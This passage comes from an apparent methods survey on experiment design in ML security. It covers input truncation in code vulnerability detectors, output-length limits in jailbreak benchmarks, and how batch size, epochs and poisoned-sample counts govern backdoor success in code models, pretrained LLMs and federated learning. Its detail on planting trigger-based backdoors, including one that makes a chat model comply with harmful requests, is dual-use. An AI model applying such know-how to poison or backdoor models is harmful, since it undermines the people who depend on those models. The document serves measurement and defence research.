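Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from eight leading conferences on security and software engineering in 2023 and 2024. They found truncation throughout 14 papers and in part of the work in another four, and judged it likely in six more, for a total of 24 papers, or a third. Only ten of the 24 discussed the problem, and none of the six likely cases did. The total is approximate because the reviewers' agreement on truncation was only fair (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

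Eight of the review's 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. To see what such limits remove, Evertz and colleagues counted the tokens in every function labelled vulnerable in three datasets, using CodeT5's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

| Vulnerable functions | Devign | DiverseVul | PrimeVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
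| Total | 12,460 | 18,945 | 6,004 | 37,409 |
| Over 512 tokens | 5,196 (41.7%) | 9,814 (51.8%) | 3,897 (64.9%) | 18,907 (50.5%) |
| Over 1,024 tokens | 2,642 (21.2%) | 5,835 (30.8%) | 2,594 (43.2%) | 11,071 (29.6%) |
| Over 2,048 tokens | 984 (7.9%) | 2,747 (14.5%) | 1,357 (22.6%) | 5,088 (13.6%) |

The last column adds up the counts. Evertz and colleagues give two figures for the share of functions over 512 tokens. The 49.3% in their text doesn't match their own counts, and the 52.8% in their table is the plain average of the three percentages, which gives PrimeVul as much weight as DiverseVul even though DiverseVul has three times as many vulnerable functions. The counts are the safest figures to cite, and the differences between datasets matter more than any average. A 512-token limit truncates almost two thirds of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul and about two fifths of those in Devign.

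These figures measure how many functions are truncated, not how much accuracy is lost as a result. A 520-token function that loses a few closing brackets counts the same as a 20,000-token function that loses nearly all of its code. Evertz and colleagues note that the figures can also understate the problem, because recognising a vulnerability often requires code from outside the function.

### What truncation costs in accuracy

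Measuring the loss requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and compares the results. In *Data and Context Matter*, Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of UniXcoder, another pre-trained model of code, one with a limit of 512 tokens and the other with a limit of 1,024. They tested both on BigVul, a large vulnerability dataset, and reported F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's warnings that are right) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that it finds).

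| Model | F1 at 512 tokens | F1 at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 91% | Cannot read this many |
| UniXcoder-Base | 84.68% | 94.23% |
| UniXcoder-Base-Nine | 88.8% | 94.73% |

Raising the maximum input length from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased F1 by six to ten points and reversed a ranking. CodeBERT, which can read at most 512 tokens, beat both versions of UniXcoder when they had the same limit but lost to both when they read 1,024. The best model therefore depends on whether the experiment holds all three to CodeBERT's maximum or lets each use its own.

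The size of the gain may not carry over to other data. Safdar and colleagues point out that BigVul contains many wrong labels and duplicates. A longer input may make a duplicate easier to recognise. Bian and colleagues kept the two versions of each function together when they split BigVul into training and test sets, and measured an F1 of only 57% for CodeBERT.

On PrimeVul, Bian and colleagues found that reading whole functions did not improve F1. When they replaced CodeBERT's 510-token input with overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens that together covered the function, F1 went from 0.225 to 0.219. The windows gave the model more code but split it into smaller pieces, so the loss of connections between distant lines may have offset any benefit from the extra code.

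The flat result may also mean that F1 hardly depends on whether the detector's input includes the flaw. In PrimeVul's training set, the share of vulnerable functions rises from 0.27% among the shortest fifth of functions to 9.38% among the longest fifth. A rule based only on length scores 0.813 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. CodeBERT scores 0.836. Length alone therefore does nearly as well as CodeBERT on this measure, so truncating the code can do little to lower the score.

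A stricter test is whether the detector rates a vulnerable function above its fixed version. Bian and colleagues also trained a detector on such pairs and designed it to rely less on length. It ranked 59.4% of test pairs correctly when it read whole functions and 48.9% when it read only the first 510 tokens. The truncated version also lacked two extra training terms. Without those terms, the full version scored 54.9%, so reading the whole function accounts for about six of the 10.5 points. Where the fix lay entirely past the limit, the truncated version scored 48%, close to the 50% expected for identical inputs, and the full version scored 63%.

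Li and colleagues tried to fit the relevant code into 512 tokens instead of raising the limit. They selected lines with features such as function calls, array accesses and pointers, added the lines connected to them, and stopped at 512 tokens. Models fine-tuned on this shortened code performed 4% better on average. They also shortened the test functions, so the gain comes from both better training examples and better test inputs.

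None of these ablations attacked the models, so the effect on ASR remains unmeasured, and it could go in either direction.

Large language models can take in far more than 1,024 tokens, so single functions are rarely truncated, but the models can perform worse on long inputs. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) reports that models became worse at predicting the output of code as the input grew, and that the decline was largest for smaller models. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models had difficulty finding vulnerabilities in files close to their maximum input length. Splitting the files into smaller chunks raised recall by more than 37% on average but lowered precision.

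*SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI tools for code, reports the opposite trend for functions, with higher F1 on longer ones. This could happen even if long functions are no easier to classify, because the same detector gets a higher F1 when a larger share of the functions are vulnerable. For example, a detector that finds 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 44% if a tenth of the functions are vulnerable and 80% if half are. Where long functions are more often vulnerable, as in PrimeVul, this effect alone will tend to make F1 rise with length.

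### Why equal limits do not mean equal inputs

Tokenizers differ in how finely they split code. If one model's tokens average three characters and another's average four, a limit of 512 tokens covers 1,536 characters for the first model and 2,048, a third more, for the second. A new variable name may also take one token in one model and four in another, so it pushes different amounts of code past the limit. In their padding experiment, Bian and colleagues therefore had to match lengths separately for four models' tokenizers. The 133 pairs are those for which an exact match was possible under all four.

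Formatting also changes the input length. According to Li and colleagues, the usual preprocessing for CodeBERT removes line breaks, while PDBERT's keeps them. Using one method for both models would make their inputs more alike but could harm the model trained on the other format. When they removed line breaks only at test time, PDBERT's performance fell by about 6.9%.

Some preparation methods shorten the input by removing what an attack changes. *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) used a tool that cut the average function from 374 to 300 tokens, so truncation affected fewer functions. The tool also removed all function and variable names. A renaming attack would probably fail against a victim model with this preparation, but the low attack success rate would be due to the tool, not the model.

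The form of the input can affect its length more than the tokenizer does. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) compared source code with a text version of its syntax tree, which shows the code's grammatical structure. With longer samples, many of the trees exceeded a limit of 4,096 tokens, so the study left them out of that comparison.

To give several models the same code, an experimenter can cut every function at the same line or character before tokenizing it, then check that the result fits within each model's limit. The models then receive the same information but don't use the same amount of computation, because a tokenizer that splits code more finely produces more tokens to process. This method is suitable for comparing how well models analyze the same code. To compare what they can do with a similar amount of computation, an experimenter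 can set an equal token limit instead.

### Alternatives to truncation

Many researchers avoid truncation by leaving out long functions. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) kept only functions of up to 1,024 tokens, the most that UniXcoder can read, so that every model received complete inputs. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to short functions. By Evertz and colleagues' counts, such a filter would remove about 43% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions. It would also change the class balance, because vulnerable functions tend to be longer than safe ones.

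*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) shortens the long functions instead. If a pair of vulnerable and fixed functions exceeds 1,500 characters, the method keeps only the lines that the fix changed and up to eight lines around them. This keeps the flaw in the input but requires the fix, which a scanner looking for unknown vulnerabilities doesn't have. Scores on such inputs measure how well a model judges a suspicious passage that someone has already found.

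A sliding window covers the whole input, so the flaw's location need not be known in advance. *Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan* (2026) divides long programs into windows of 2,048 tokens that overlap by a quarter, runs the model on each and combines the results. The rule for combining them is then part of the system under attack. If one suspicious window is enough to flag a program, an attacker who wants to hide a flaw has to fool the model on every window that would raise an alarm, whereas an attacker who wants a false alarm has to fool it on only one. Even without an attack, a program with more windows has more chances of a false alarm.

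### The length of the answer

Models that write answers also have a limit on how many tokens they may generate. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that this limit could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They concluded that comparisons across earlier papers were effectively meaningless because those papers had not standardised the limit.

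Attack success scores changed with answer length when the judge searched answers for certain phrases. Such a judge typically counts an attack as successful if it finds no standard refusal. An answer that is cut off early may end before the model refuses, and any judge may miss harmful content that would have come later. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the answer length at 512 tokens, which was enough for the score to stabilize, and introduced a judging method that depends less on length.

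A fixed length of 512 tokens would be too short for many newer models, which write long reasoning before they answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) asked models whether functions were vulnerable and varied the number of tokens allowed. PrimeVul's released settings allow 1,024 tokens for an answer with reasoning, while recent studies allow 16,000 to 32,000.

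| Tokens allowed | GPT-5.2: answers without a verdict | DeepSeek-R1: answers without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 19.3% | Not reported |
| 4,096 | 0.6% | 11.0% |
| 32,768 | 0% | 0.6% |

The same limit also affects models differently here, because they need different amounts of space to finish. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached even the 32,768-token limit in 10% of its answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk recorded missing verdicts as a separate outcome. If they had counted them as "safe", a low limit would have looked like a failure to find vulnerabilities. In an attack experiment, counting missing verdicts as "safe" would let an attack succeed just by making the model write more.

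Raising the limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens had a small effect on the final score. The share of pairs in which GPT-5.2 judged both functions correctly rose from 6.7% to 8.9%. With only 90 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to +6.7 points, so the longer limit may have made no difference. The 30% from HarmBench is therefore not a general estimate of the effect of output length, which needs checking for each task and judge.

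A longer input can also leave less room for the answer, because the two often share one context window, the total number of tokens a model can handle. For models with small windows, Cichoń and Dmitruk reserved 4,096 tokens for the input and left the rest for the answer. A model with a window of 8,192 tokens therefore had 4,096 for its answer, an eighth of what models with larger windows had.

### A procedure for choosing the limit

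An experimenter can choose the limit before running any attack, using training and validation data.

1. Plot the length of every input, using the victim's own tokenizer and including any prompt. The plot should show how many inputs fall in each range of lengths, as *SecCodePRM* (2026) does next to its accuracy figures. That study's accuracy dipped sharply for very short pieces of code, but there were too few of them to establish a real effect.

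2. Count the inputs that each candidate limit would truncate, separately for vulnerable and safe functions. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) gives such a count for one class: 426 of 1,055 vulnerable functions exceeded its limit. Where the position of the flaw, edit or trigger is known, count how often it falls past the limit. For a backdoor, this gives *h*.

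3. Score truncated and complete inputs separately. Long functions differ from short ones in other ways, such as how many variables they contain, so a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that truncation caused it. Scoring the same long functions again under a higher limit is a better test.

4. Choose the limit according to the claim. If the claim concerns a particular system, use that system's limit. Otherwise, raise the limit until truncation can no longer explain a difference of the size that matters. For a backdoor, truncation lowers the measured ASR by *h*(*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.001, keeping that loss below one percentage point requires an *h* of about 1% or less.

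The made-up results below show why the third step matters. The experimenter trains and attacks the same type of victim with two limits.

| Length of function | Limit 512: right before the attack | Limit 512: ASR | Limit 1,024: right before the attack | Limit 1,024: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 tokens | 500 | 40% | 500 | 40% |
| 513 to 1,024 tokens | 200 | 20% | 250 | 44% |
| All | 700 | 34.3% | 750 | 41.3% |

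With the longer limit, the ASR changes only for the longer functions, although from the totals alone the victim seems somewhat easier to attack overall. With a limit of 512, these functions seem unusually resistant, perhaps because many of the attacker's edits never reached the model. Some of the change could also come from the 50 additional functions that the victim now classifies correctly, so the experimenter should compare the ASR on the functions that the victim classified correctly under both limits.

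A higher limit needs more memory, which often forces the experimenter to use a smaller batch size. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, trains its detector with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a batch size of one. A smaller batch size also means more updates per epoch, so a comparison between two limits no longer isolates the effect of input length. Gradient accumulation avoids this by combining the gradients from several small batches into one update. The experimenter can then keep the effective batch size and the number of updates the same under both limits.

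## Setting epochs and batch size when training data are poisoned

Changing the batch size also changes how strongly each training example affects the model. With clean data this seldom matters much, because the model has thousands of examples of most things it needs to learn. But a backdoor may depend on ten poisoned examples among ten thousand, and whether the model learns it can depend on how often it trains on those ten and how many other examples are in the same batches.

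### Counting updates and exposures

For every example in a batch, the training program computes a gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase the error on that example. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way. If θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and *g* for each example's gradient, one update with batch size *B* is

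θ(new) = θ − η × (*g*₁ + … + *g*_B) / *B*

A poisoned example pairs the trigger with the output the attacker wants, so every update that includes one strengthens the link between them. Updates from clean examples mostly have little effect on the link because those examples lack the trigger, though they can weaken it as a side effect.

Suppose the training set has *N* examples, *m* of them poisoned, and training lasts *E* epochs. Count one exposure each time the model trains on a poisoned example. Then:

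- updates = *E* × *N*/*B*, with *N*/*B* rounded up
- exposures = *E* × *m*
- batches containing poison, per epoch ≈ (*N*/*B*) × [1 − (1 − *B*/*N*)^*m*]

The last formula holds because a batch misses a given poisoned example with probability 1 − *B*/*N*, and misses all *m* of them with probability of about (1 − *B*/*N*)^*m*. Here *m* includes only the poisoned examples whose trigger remains after truncation.

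With *N* = 10,000, *m* = 10 and *E* = 10, the counts are as follows.

| | Batch size 1 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per epoch | 10,000 | 313 |
| Updates in ten epochs | 100,000 | 3,130 |
| Batches containing poison, per epoch | 10 | about 9.9 |
| Poison's usual share of such a batch | all of it | 1/32 |
| Exposures in ten epochs | 100 | 100 |

Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 hardly changes the number of updates that include poison, because ten poisoned examples nearly always land in ten different batches. But the poisoned example supplies the only gradient in each of those updates at batch size 1, and one of 32 gradients at batch size 32.

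If the learning rate and the number of epochs stay the same, a larger batch weakens training on clean and poisoned examples by the same factor. Each use of an example moves the parameters by η/*B* times its gradient, where η is the learning rate and *B* is the batch size. Over *E* epochs on *N* examples, *m* of them poisoned, the poisoned gradients get a total weight of η*Em*/*B* and the clean ones η*E*(*N* − *m*)/*B*. If one example in 1,000 is poisoned, going from a batch size of 1 to 32 divides both totals by 32 and leaves their ratio at 1 to 999.

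The sum is only a guide, because gradients shrink as the model learns and common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update instead of applying the average gradient directly.

### Batch size and epochs in code summarization

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, measured how the number of epochs and batch size affect backdoors in models that write short descriptions of code. They fine-tuned three pre-trained code models (CodeT5, its successor CodeT5+, and PLBART), mostly on 10,000 Java functions. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all test functions containing the trigger for which the model writes the attacker's chosen text, whether or not it described the function well beforehand.

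The experiments used three types of trigger, none of which changes the program's behaviour. A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code every time. A grammar trigger is dead code assembled at random from a small set of patterns. For the third type, a language model writes a new trigger for each function. At equal poisoning rates below 0.1%, fixed triggers generally had the highest attack success rate and model-written triggers the lowest, probably because a pattern that never varies is easier to learn.

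By default, Wang and colleagues trained for ten epochs with a batch size of 1, a learning rate of 0.00005 and an input limit of 320 tokens. They chose a batch size of 1 because limited memory often forces developers to use small batches and because it gave the strongest backdoors. They used BLEU-4, which measures the overlap between a model's summary and a human one, to check that the models still worked. With clean training data, CodeT5 scored 19.3, CodeT5+ 19.2 and PLBART 18.3, close to the published figures.

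Attacks were much more successful with smaller batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or ten poisoned functions, the mean attack success rate over all models and triggers fell from more than 80% at batch size 1 to less than 5% at batch size 32. Every combination of model and trigger followed the same trend. Wang and colleagues confirmed it with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on pairs of results that shared a model, trigger type and poisoning rate. Smaller batches tended to give higher success rates, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. The test does not explain why batch size has this effect.

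The experiments on the number of epochs focused on poisoning rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, because at 5% the attack success rate (ASR) already exceeded 99% after one epoch. ASR was lower in epochs 1 to 3 than in epochs 4 to 10. With five poisoned functions (0.05%), ASR for CodeT5 and PLBART averaged below 0.01% in the first three epochs.

More training did not always help the attacker, though. With a fixed trigger and the same five poisoned functions, the ASR against CodeT5+ was over 90% at epoch 4 and then fell steadily to about 25% at epoch 10. An experimenter would therefore have judged the vulnerability severe after four epochs but moderate after ten.

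Wang and colleagues think the decline probably comes from overfitting. With so few poisoned functions, the model may memorize each one whole and stop relying on the trigger they share. This explanation is plausible and easy to test. If it is right, the model at epoch 10 should still produce the attacker's text for the five functions it trained on but fail on new functions with the same trigger. Results based on five examples could also depend heavily on which five are used, so repeating the run with another five would show whether the decline is typical.

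### Dilution or too little training

Wang and colleagues expected smaller batches to help the attacker because clean examples dilute the poison in larger ones. They also suggested that ten poisoned examples give only five to ten poisoned updates per epoch at batch size 2, since two of them may share a batch. With 10,000 shuffled examples, two poisoned examples would share a batch only about once in 220 epochs. This reduces the number of poisoned updates by almost nothing, so the argument depends on dilution.

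The model trained at batch size 32 may have resisted the backdoor only because it had not learned much of anything, rather than because of dilution. The study gives a single learning rate and lists the learning rate among the factors it did not examine, so the rate very likely stayed at 0.00005 for every batch size. Ten epochs meant 100,000 updates at batch size 1 but about 3,130 at batch size 32, which is fewer than the model with batch size 1 made in the first third of its first epoch.

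That is clearly part of the explanation for PLBART. Its BLEU-4 score at batch size 32 was 2.7, so it had not learned to summarize code either. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ lost much less and stayed above 17. PLBART also cannot account for the whole fall in the average. The nine combinations of model and trigger have a mean below 5%, so they total less than 45 points. Even if PLBART's three were all zero, the other six averaged less than 7.5%.

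A good BLEU-4 score doesn't prove that CodeT5 trained long enough to learn a backdoor. A pre-trained model may need only a little fine-tuning to describe code well, but it has to learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's text from scratch.

A control experiment would largely separate the two explanations. The experimenter keeps the batch size at 32 and the number of epochs at ten, so the model still has 100 exposures to poison, but tries higher learning rates until the clean validation score matches that of the batch-size-1 model. If the ASR returns to around 80%, too little training was the cause. If it stays near 5%, dilution is the better explanation. The experimenter also reports the ASR at every learning rate tried, including those slightly above the best one, because clean quality can recover before the backdoor does.

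The reverse run, a useful check, keeps the batch size at 1 and divides the learning rate by 32. This removes the dilution but leaves the total amount of training roughly as it was at batch size 32. If ASR still collapses, weak training is enough to produce the result.

Adding epochs would be a poor substitute for either run. Reaching 100,000 updates at batch size 32 takes about 320 epochs, which raises the number of exposures from 100 to 3,200.

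Some evidence on dilution comes from much larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter language model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every update, every second or every fifth). The total number of poisoned examples mattered most. When batches contained a larger share of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor, the opposite of what simple dilution would predict.

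Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, and that packing the poison into fewer batches makes some of it ineffective. If so, batch sizes of 1 and 32 should have been about equally dangerous in the code experiment, because both gave roughly 100 poisoned updates, unless each update at batch size 32 was too weak to count. This favours the undertraining explanation only mildly, because the lowest share of poison in a batch that they tested was 10%, about three times the 1/32 in the code experiment, and the model and task were very different.

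They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Training for one epoch with a batch size of 32 and the same learning rate of 0.00005 still implanted the backdoor, so a batch size of 32 does not always prevent backdoors.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to use larger batches as a precaution. I would be cautious about this until someone has run the control.

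If the benefit comes from too little training, it will disappear when a developer raises the learning rate to get good summaries back.

### Why a poisoning rate is not enough

Researchers largely overlooked the effects of batch size and epochs for years, probably because early experiments poisoned so much of the training data. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) introduced the fixed and grammar triggers that later studies of code adopted. They cite image-model studies that poisoned 5% or 10% of the training data, and in one case up to 20%. At 5%, a training set of 10,000 examples contains 500 poisoned ones, and about four in five batches of 32 include at least one.

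Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) showed in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* how much the results of such experiments depended on their settings. They rebuilt the original tests of four attacks on image classifiers, then changed one component at a time and averaged 100 trials for each version. Two of the attacks plant backdoors. The other two, feature collision and convex polytope, need no trigger and try to make the model misclassify one particular image.

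In the original settings, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. With the random flips and crops that are standard in training image models, the figures fell to 51% and 19%. Flips and crops also make exposures harder to count, because the model trains on a slightly different version of each poisoned image in every epoch.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then kept the poisoning rate at 1% and changed the size of the training set. Success rates changed substantially but in no consistent direction. The curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed, so which attack looked stronger depended on the size of the training set. They concluded that matching the percentage of poison is not enough to compare attacks across datasets of different sizes.

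One benchmark fixes the training settings. In one of its tests, the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. The attacker may alter 500 images, or 1%. Five of the six attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials, and the best, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. In another test, the victim fine-tunes only the last layer of a pre-trained model on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisoned, again 1%. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of those trials when the attacker knew the pre-trained model, compared with 2.33% when the victim trained from scratch.

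Exposure counts are useful for comparing runs of the same attack, but not for comparing different kinds of attack. The from-scratch test gives the model 100,000 exposures to poison, a thousand times as many as the ten poisoned functions provide in the code experiment, yet most of the attacks fail. The poisoned images keep plausible labels and differ only slightly from ordinary ones, so each exposure teaches the model much less than code paired with the attacker's chosen text does.

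Wang and colleagues later used absolute numbers of poisoned functions instead of percentages, and varied both that number and the size of the training set. The table gives the ASR for fixed, grammar and model-written triggers, in that order.

| Poisoned functions | Training set | Poisoning rate | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 51.4%, 42.4%, 71.1% | over 90% for all three |
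| 20 | 300,000 | 0.0067% | 82.9%, 51.8%, under 2% | 61.1%, 10.3%, 49.3% |
| 20 | 454,451 | 0.0044% | 2.2%, 14.1%, 0% | 2.9%, 0.2%, 0.02% |

Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned functions is a good predictor of attack success on its own. With a fixed trigger, 20 poisoned functions in 300,000 worked better against CodeT5 than eight in 10,000, although the poisoning rate was twelve times lower. But 20 poisoned functions almost stopped working when the training set grew to 454,451, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 14.1%. The study's abstract describes this last case as a successful backdoor, which overstates the result. PLBART had an ASR of zero with 20 poisoned functions at every training-set size from 100,000 to 300,000.

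Results from single runs also look noisy. With the grammar trigger, the attack success rate against CodeT5 was 10% at 250,000 training functions and 51.8% at 300,000. Extra clean data should not make a backdoor easier to learn, so this gap of about 40 points may come from the random seed or from which functions were poisoned. Differences of that size between other single runs could also be noise.

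The trigger also affects ASR. Wang and colleagues lengthened a fixed trigger by one to ten tokens of similar rarity. With the same poisoning rate (0.05%) and number of exposures, the mean ASR against CodeT5+ was 2.4% with one to five extra tokens and 29.6% with six to ten.

The case for absolute numbers is stronger for pre-training. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more data and training each configuration with three seeds. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest's; 100 documents were not enough. In their fine-tuning experiments, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect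 on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

This does not quite agree with the collapse at 454,451 functions. In the code experiment, the number of poisoned examples may have been close to the minimum, where small changes have large effects, and in the others it may have been well above it. Or larger models may need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Either way, an experimenter should report both the number and the rate of poisoned examples.

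### When the attacker trains separately

In all of these experiments, clean and poisoned examples share one set of training settings, but in federated learning the settings can differ. Many participants, called clients, each train a copy of a model on their own data, and a central server averages the changes they send back. This process repeats over many rounds. A malicious client can plant a backdoor by training on poisoned data, and it can choose its own batch size and number of epochs.

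In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) examined 15 papers on backdoor attacks and found little agreement on training settings. Attackers used between 1 and 15 epochs of local training per round, while honest clients mostly used two, apparently by convention.

Honest clients' training settings can make an attack much more effective. In the published test of the A3FL attack, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply to 0.002 just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame replaced this schedule with a constant rate of 0.02 and changed nothing else. With the constant rate, the backdoor's success after the attack ended was about 42% lower, and the backdoor lasted up to 79% less time. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

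They then tested four attacks on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and ten clients taking part in each round. They measured backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Guessing would give 10%. For each attack, they took the highest backdoor accuracy across the malicious clients' settings they tested. The table shows how many percentage points this figure fell when they changed one setting for the honest clients.

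| Change for honest clients | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Unclear, as some runs broke down |
| Local epochs from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training. It had little effect during an attack, but it made the backdoors fade much sooner afterwards. With weight decay, A3FL's backdoor accuracy dropped permanently below 50% in 96% less time.

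In the code experiment, smaller batches made backdoors stronger because they gave the poisoned examples stronger updates. In federated learning, smaller batches for honest clients made backdoors weaker because those clients then made more updates on clean data, which pulled the shared model away from the backdoor. The attacker can respond by also using smaller batches or by training for more epochs, but Lachnit and Karame found that the honest clients' settings limited how much this helped.

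If 100 clients share the 50,000 training images equally, each has 500. An honest client that trains for two epochs with a batch size of 64 makes 14 local updates on full batches per round. With the ten epochs and batch size of 32 that Lachnit and Karame recommend, it makes 150.

With those settings and a learning rate of 0.15 that shrinks slightly each round, the Chameleon attack's backdoor accuracy fell from 72.3% to 12.3% even with no defence in place, although the attacker could retune its own settings in response. Clean accuracy during the attack fell from 88.9% to 84.7%. A3FL's backdoor accuracy fell by only about ten points during the attack, but by more than 50 points afterwards.

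Lachnit and Karame argue that their settings require no more computation overall, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. Fewer rounds mean less communication, but each round has ten local epochs instead of two. A client that took part in every round would therefore make 1,640 passes over its data instead of 494, more than three times as many.

The evidence for batch size is also weaker than the table suggests. In a regression on all five settings, batch size had a clear effect on how long backdoors lasted but no statistically significant effect on their accuracy during the attack (*p* = 0.071). Together, the settings explained less than a fifth of the variation in each outcome. All the experiments used image classifiers, so the recommended values may not suit models of text or code.

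### Choosing and stating the settings

Unless the attacker controls the training, experimenters should use clean data to choose the victim's training settings. Someone who fine-tunes a model without knowing about the poison will choose the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs that give the best validation score on clean data. An experimenter who instead chooses the settings with the highest attack success rate is simulating a victim who helps the attacker.

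*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a batch size of 2, two epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it uses a batch size of 16, three epochs and a learning rate of 0.00005. The paper explains that it chose these values because they gave the best balance between the attack's effectiveness and the model's ordinary usefulness. They suit a study of what an attacker who controls training can achieve, but they could overstate the danger to a victim who tunes for usefulness alone. Because the settings differ between the two training methods, any gap in attack success rate would combine the effect of the method with the effects of batch size, epochs and learning rate.

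In a poisoning experiment on a classifier, researchers at Anthropic chose settings closer to what the victim would want. They picked the learning rate by testing classifiers on a curated set of adversarial examples, and reported the attack success rate for the two training-set sizes at which an unpoisoned classifier was hardest to attack. They ran three trials of each setting.

Researchers studying the effect of batch size need to retune the learning rate at each value and report the clean score with every ASR. In other experiments, a single batch size is enough, provided that both sides of a comparison use it. Researchers who use gradient accumulation should report the effective batch size, which is the number of examples per device multiplied by the number of devices and the number of accumulated batches.

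Reporting the attack success rate after every epoch is more informative than reporting only the final value, because the rate can fall as well as rise. The main reported figure should come from the epoch with the best clean validation score. It can also matter whether these values come from saved checkpoints of one run or from separate runs, because a learning-rate schedule depends on the planned length of training.

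The amount of poison should produce an ASR that can still rise or fall. If every run reaches 99%, or every run stays at zero, the experiment can't show the effect of changing the batch size or trigger. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they studied how rare tokens in a trigger affect the ASR. They raised the batch size to 4 for that experiment because it gave moderate success rates on all three models. A few pilot runs with, for example, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 poisoned examples will usually locate the range where the ASR climbs. In that range, an experimenter should repeat each run with different poisoned examples as well as different seeds.

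A paper can state all of these settings in a few lines, for example: "We trained on 10,000 functions, of which 10 contained a trigger within the input limit. We trained for 10 epochs with an effective batch size of 32, giving 3,130 updates and 100 exposures to poisoned examples. We chose the learning rate from five values by clean validation score, separately for each batch size, and shuffled the data before every epoch." The order of the data is worth stating because clean training after the last poisoned example can erode a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the ASR of their language-switching backdoors declined slowly over at least 1,700 further clean updates, and at different speeds even though all had started near 100%.

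## Setting the victim's training when measuring robustness and privacy

Training settings also affect how well a model resists attack when nobody has tampered with its training data. The same setting can help against one kind of attacker and hurt against another, so the ranking of two models may depend on which attack the experimenter runs.

### Learning rate and two kinds of attack

An attacker who cannot inspect a model's parameters has two main options. In a transfer attack, they train their own models, called surrogates, for the same task. They make adversarial examples against the surrogates and submit these examples to the victim, hoping they also work on it. In a query attack, they send the victim many slightly altered inputs and use its answers to find a change that works.

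In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured how learning rate, weight decay, batch size and momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) affect resistance to transfer and query attacks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying one setting at a time and averaging three runs for each value. Both attacks used 1,000 test images and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various designs. The query attack, SquareAttack, tries random square patches and was allowed 500 queries.

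They also tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several models. The table gives results for a single model and for an ensemble of three models, each trained on a separate third of the data.

| Learning rate | Single: clean accuracy | Single: robust, transfer | Single: robust, query | Ensemble: clean accuracy | Ensemble: robust, transfer | Ensemble: robust, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
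| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% | 75% | 62% | 20% |
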